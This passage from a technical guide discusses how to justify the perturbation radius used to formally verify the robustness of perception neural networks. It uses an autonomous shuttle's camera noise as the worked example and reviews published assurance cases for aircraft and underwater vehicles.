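| Does one number suit every input? | "We used the same ε for speed, slope and temperature" | It is too wide for one sensor or too narrow for another |
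| How often may a disturbance leave the region, and who decided? | "We took three standard deviations" | Nobody has connected it to a failure rate, and almost every frame lies outside |
| Does the correct answer stay the same throughout the region? | "Nobody would notice a change of 6 levels" | A small change can still hide a faint obstacle |
| When did you fix the number? | "It is the largest radius that verified" | It describes the network |
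| What happened on the frames without a proof? | "82% of the answered frames passed" | It leaves out 340 frames of 1,000 |
| What would show you that the number is wrong? | "There would be an incident" | The passengers would find out first |

A small difference in camera noise can change the answer to the third question. If the laboratory camera has noise of 2.0 levels and the cameras in the fleet have 2.3, the noise limit after averaging rises from 4.25 to 4.9 levels and the total rises to 6.4, which the radius of 6 no longer covers. The assessor should ask for serial numbers, the gain setting and the temperature, and for measurements of more than one camera.

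The shuttle's own record fails the fourth question because its noise figure of 2.0 levels applies at the brightness of the wall. Noise grows with brightness, and in the bright sky it is 2.5 levels. After averaging, the limit there is 5.3 levels, and rounding and drift raise it to 6.8. Every pixel brighter than about level 175 has a limit above 6. An input box with a half-width of 7 for those pixels and 6 for the rest fixes this, and both half-widths are below the 7.5 that could hide an 8 cm pole.

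The region has grown, so the team has to repeat its 540 proofs. The 120 counterexamples remain valid because they also lie inside the larger region. Changing the region after seeing the verifier's results would normally be suspicious, but here the reason comes from the camera and the change makes the requirement harder to meet. The record should contain the old and new widths, the date and the reason.

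When inputs come from different sensors, each input needs at least its own width. Grese and Pasareanu also describe a check that changes one input at a time, with separate limits for increases and decreases. This suits a wheel-speed sensor that reads too low when the wheel slides but almost never too high. But checking inputs one at a time can't replace a proof over all the sensors together, as the two angles in Krish and colleagues' aircraft showed.

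Even an honest team will rarely say that it chose the largest radius it could verify, but an assessor can often recognise this. Suppose the specified radius is 5.5 levels, and the verifier proves every frame at that radius but only 71% at 6. The assessor should ask for the version of the specification written before the first verifier run. If the radius was 6 in that version, the team has to explain what it has since learned about the camera that justifies the reduction.

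Question five also needs an answer from someone outside the network team. Whoever accepts the risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour should have signed for it, and also has to accept that one radius covers only noise. The argument does not cover a loose lens or a wet window, however small the failure rate is.

### What a conventional radius can support

A conventional radius is sometimes acceptable. Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer has to choose between two suppliers' networks before it has bought a camera. It has no noise measurements, so it can't derive a radius. If both suppliers report results at 8/255, on the same frames and with the same verifier and time limit, the manufacturer can still claim that one network is robust on more of these frames than the other at 8 grey levels. The claim doesn't extend to other radii, since Bosman and colleagues found networks whose ranking reversed between a small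 radius and a larger one.

A conventional radius is also useful as a placeholder, because a proof doesn't depend on why someone chose the radius. A proof at 8 grey levels also covers the shuttle's measured total of 5.75. Before the camera arrives, the team can therefore claim that if the disturbances at the network's input stay within 8 grey levels, the estimate moves by at most 1 m on these frames. The team can later measure whether the disturbances stay within that limit.

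*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) criticises earlier work on vision-based controllers for relying on a noise bound chosen by hand, arguing that this makes formal safety guarantees impossible. That is correct for guarantees about the real vehicle. A guarantee that holds only if the noise stays below the bound is still valid, and it is useful as long as that condition is always stated with it.

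The same paper obtains its bounds from data with conformal prediction. The simplest version is the rule already used for the range of daylight. The largest of n recorded errors is the bound, and the next error exceeds it with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Meeting the shuttle's budget of 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per frame would take more than 300 billion independent recordings, so the method can replace the normal model only where the rest of the system tolerates errors above the bound much more often.

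Another advantage of a conventional radius is that an outsider chose it, which leaves the team less room to adjust the value to suit its own network. The team can still choose among conventional values after seeing its results, since the 2026 competition alone includes 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The customer can prevent this by naming the radius in the contract.

A conventional radius might also support an argument from comparison. According to Dong and colleagues, French railway law requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. If an operator already runs an older shuttle with an accepted safety record, it could require the new network to be robust on at least as many frames as the old one at the same radius. Meeting this requirement would be reasonable evidence that robustness hasn't got worse, provided that the two shuttles have similar cameras. It wouldn't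 show that either network is robust enough, since the older shuttle's record may be due to a careful driver or an empty campus.

For the finished shuttle, a radius of 8 grey levels is too large. It exceeds the label limit of 7.5 for an 8 cm pole that falls across two pixels, so the specification would require the network to report some poles that the altered image no longer shows. The manufacturer could still publish the result at 8 for comparison, but it shouldn't reject a network for failing at that radius.

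### Radii in published assurance cases

Published safety arguments rarely include a reason for the chosen radius. Searches of research papers on assurance cases, and of the public summaries of industrial projects run by EASA, found one clear example, from 2021. The newer documents focus on the structure of the argument and leave the choice of perturbation size to the product's engineers.

The example is a paper by Dong and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, that estimates how often a classifier will be wrong in use. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate the chance of an error in each by sampling, and give more weight to the regions where inputs will fall more often. To count errors, they need to know the correct label in each region, so all inputs in a region must share one label. They therefore measure r, half the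 smallest distance between training examples with different labels, and choose a radius just below it.

| Data | r | Chosen radius |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square (artificial) | 0.004013 | 0.004 |
| MNIST digits | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.106 | 0.1 |

For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises pipes, gas tanks and other objects, the same method gave a radius of 0.06, or about 15 grey levels if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. The assumptions in the argument are explicit. For instance, it includes a side-claim that the data are good enough to estimate r, which needs its own support.

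This is a real reason, but it concerns only the label limit and does not depend on how murky the water is or how much the camera's picture varies. The radius is as large as the labels allow, and the sampling is supposed to cover what happens within it.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that the assumption of a single label also fails for some MNIST digits at the same radius of 0.3. This does little damage in Dong and colleagues' method because they draw inputs uniformly from each region, and a random draw almost never produces the careful alteration that turns a 3 into a 5. A verifier searches for such inputs, so an engineer who copied the radius into a verifier's specification would have the same faulty assumption without the protection of random sampling. Dong and colleagues also ran a verifier on four regions of these sizes, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and it proved none of them.

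No regulator has approved the radius. Dong and colleagues wrote that safety standards at the time couldn't be applied to systems with learned components, and that there was no commonly acknowledged practice for certifying them. They offered the argument as a template and tried it on the simulated vehicle and on a small ground robot that reads traffic signs.

The most detailed recent case is the 2026 runway study by Paul and colleagues, which engineers at GE wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It assumes the highest design assurance level, DAL A, because a failure could be catastrophic. The hazard assessment includes a failure to be robust to variations such as image noise, tilt and stretching. To prevent this, the training data must include "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions. The requirement doesn't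 specify the size of these variations, so one team could satisfy its wording with images tilted by a tenth of a degree and another with images tilted by ten degrees.

Paul and colleagues leave the evidence for each step to the engineers of a specific product, so those engineers have to supply the missing size. The report does suggest who should take part, since it wants the customer, the safety engineers, the AI engineers and the regulator's representatives, among others, to agree on the operating conditions. It also separates the data for developing the network from the data for qualifying it. For the shuttle, the assessor shouldn't judge the result on the frames the team used to tune its preprocessing and its noise limits.

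The aircraft's system also tolerates some errors, which affects how strict a radius has to be. Three networks read three cameras, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. The shuttle makes ten estimates a second, so it would travel 10 m in ten cycles, which is most of its stopping distance. The same rule would therefore give the shuttle little protection, and a coverage level that suits the aircraft can't simply be reused for a road vehicle.

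Industrial work with verifiers gives less detail. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration with Collins Aerospace that ended with a report in April 2023, applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The public summary describes concrete evidence on the network's stability and robustness, but gives no perturbation size. In *Robustness Verification*, slides from November 2024 on networks that stand in for slower models, Ducoffe defines local stability over a region marked as 5% of |X| around an input, with lower and upper limits on the output. The slide gives no reason for the 5%. An assessor who received this definition as a specification would have to start with the first question in the table.
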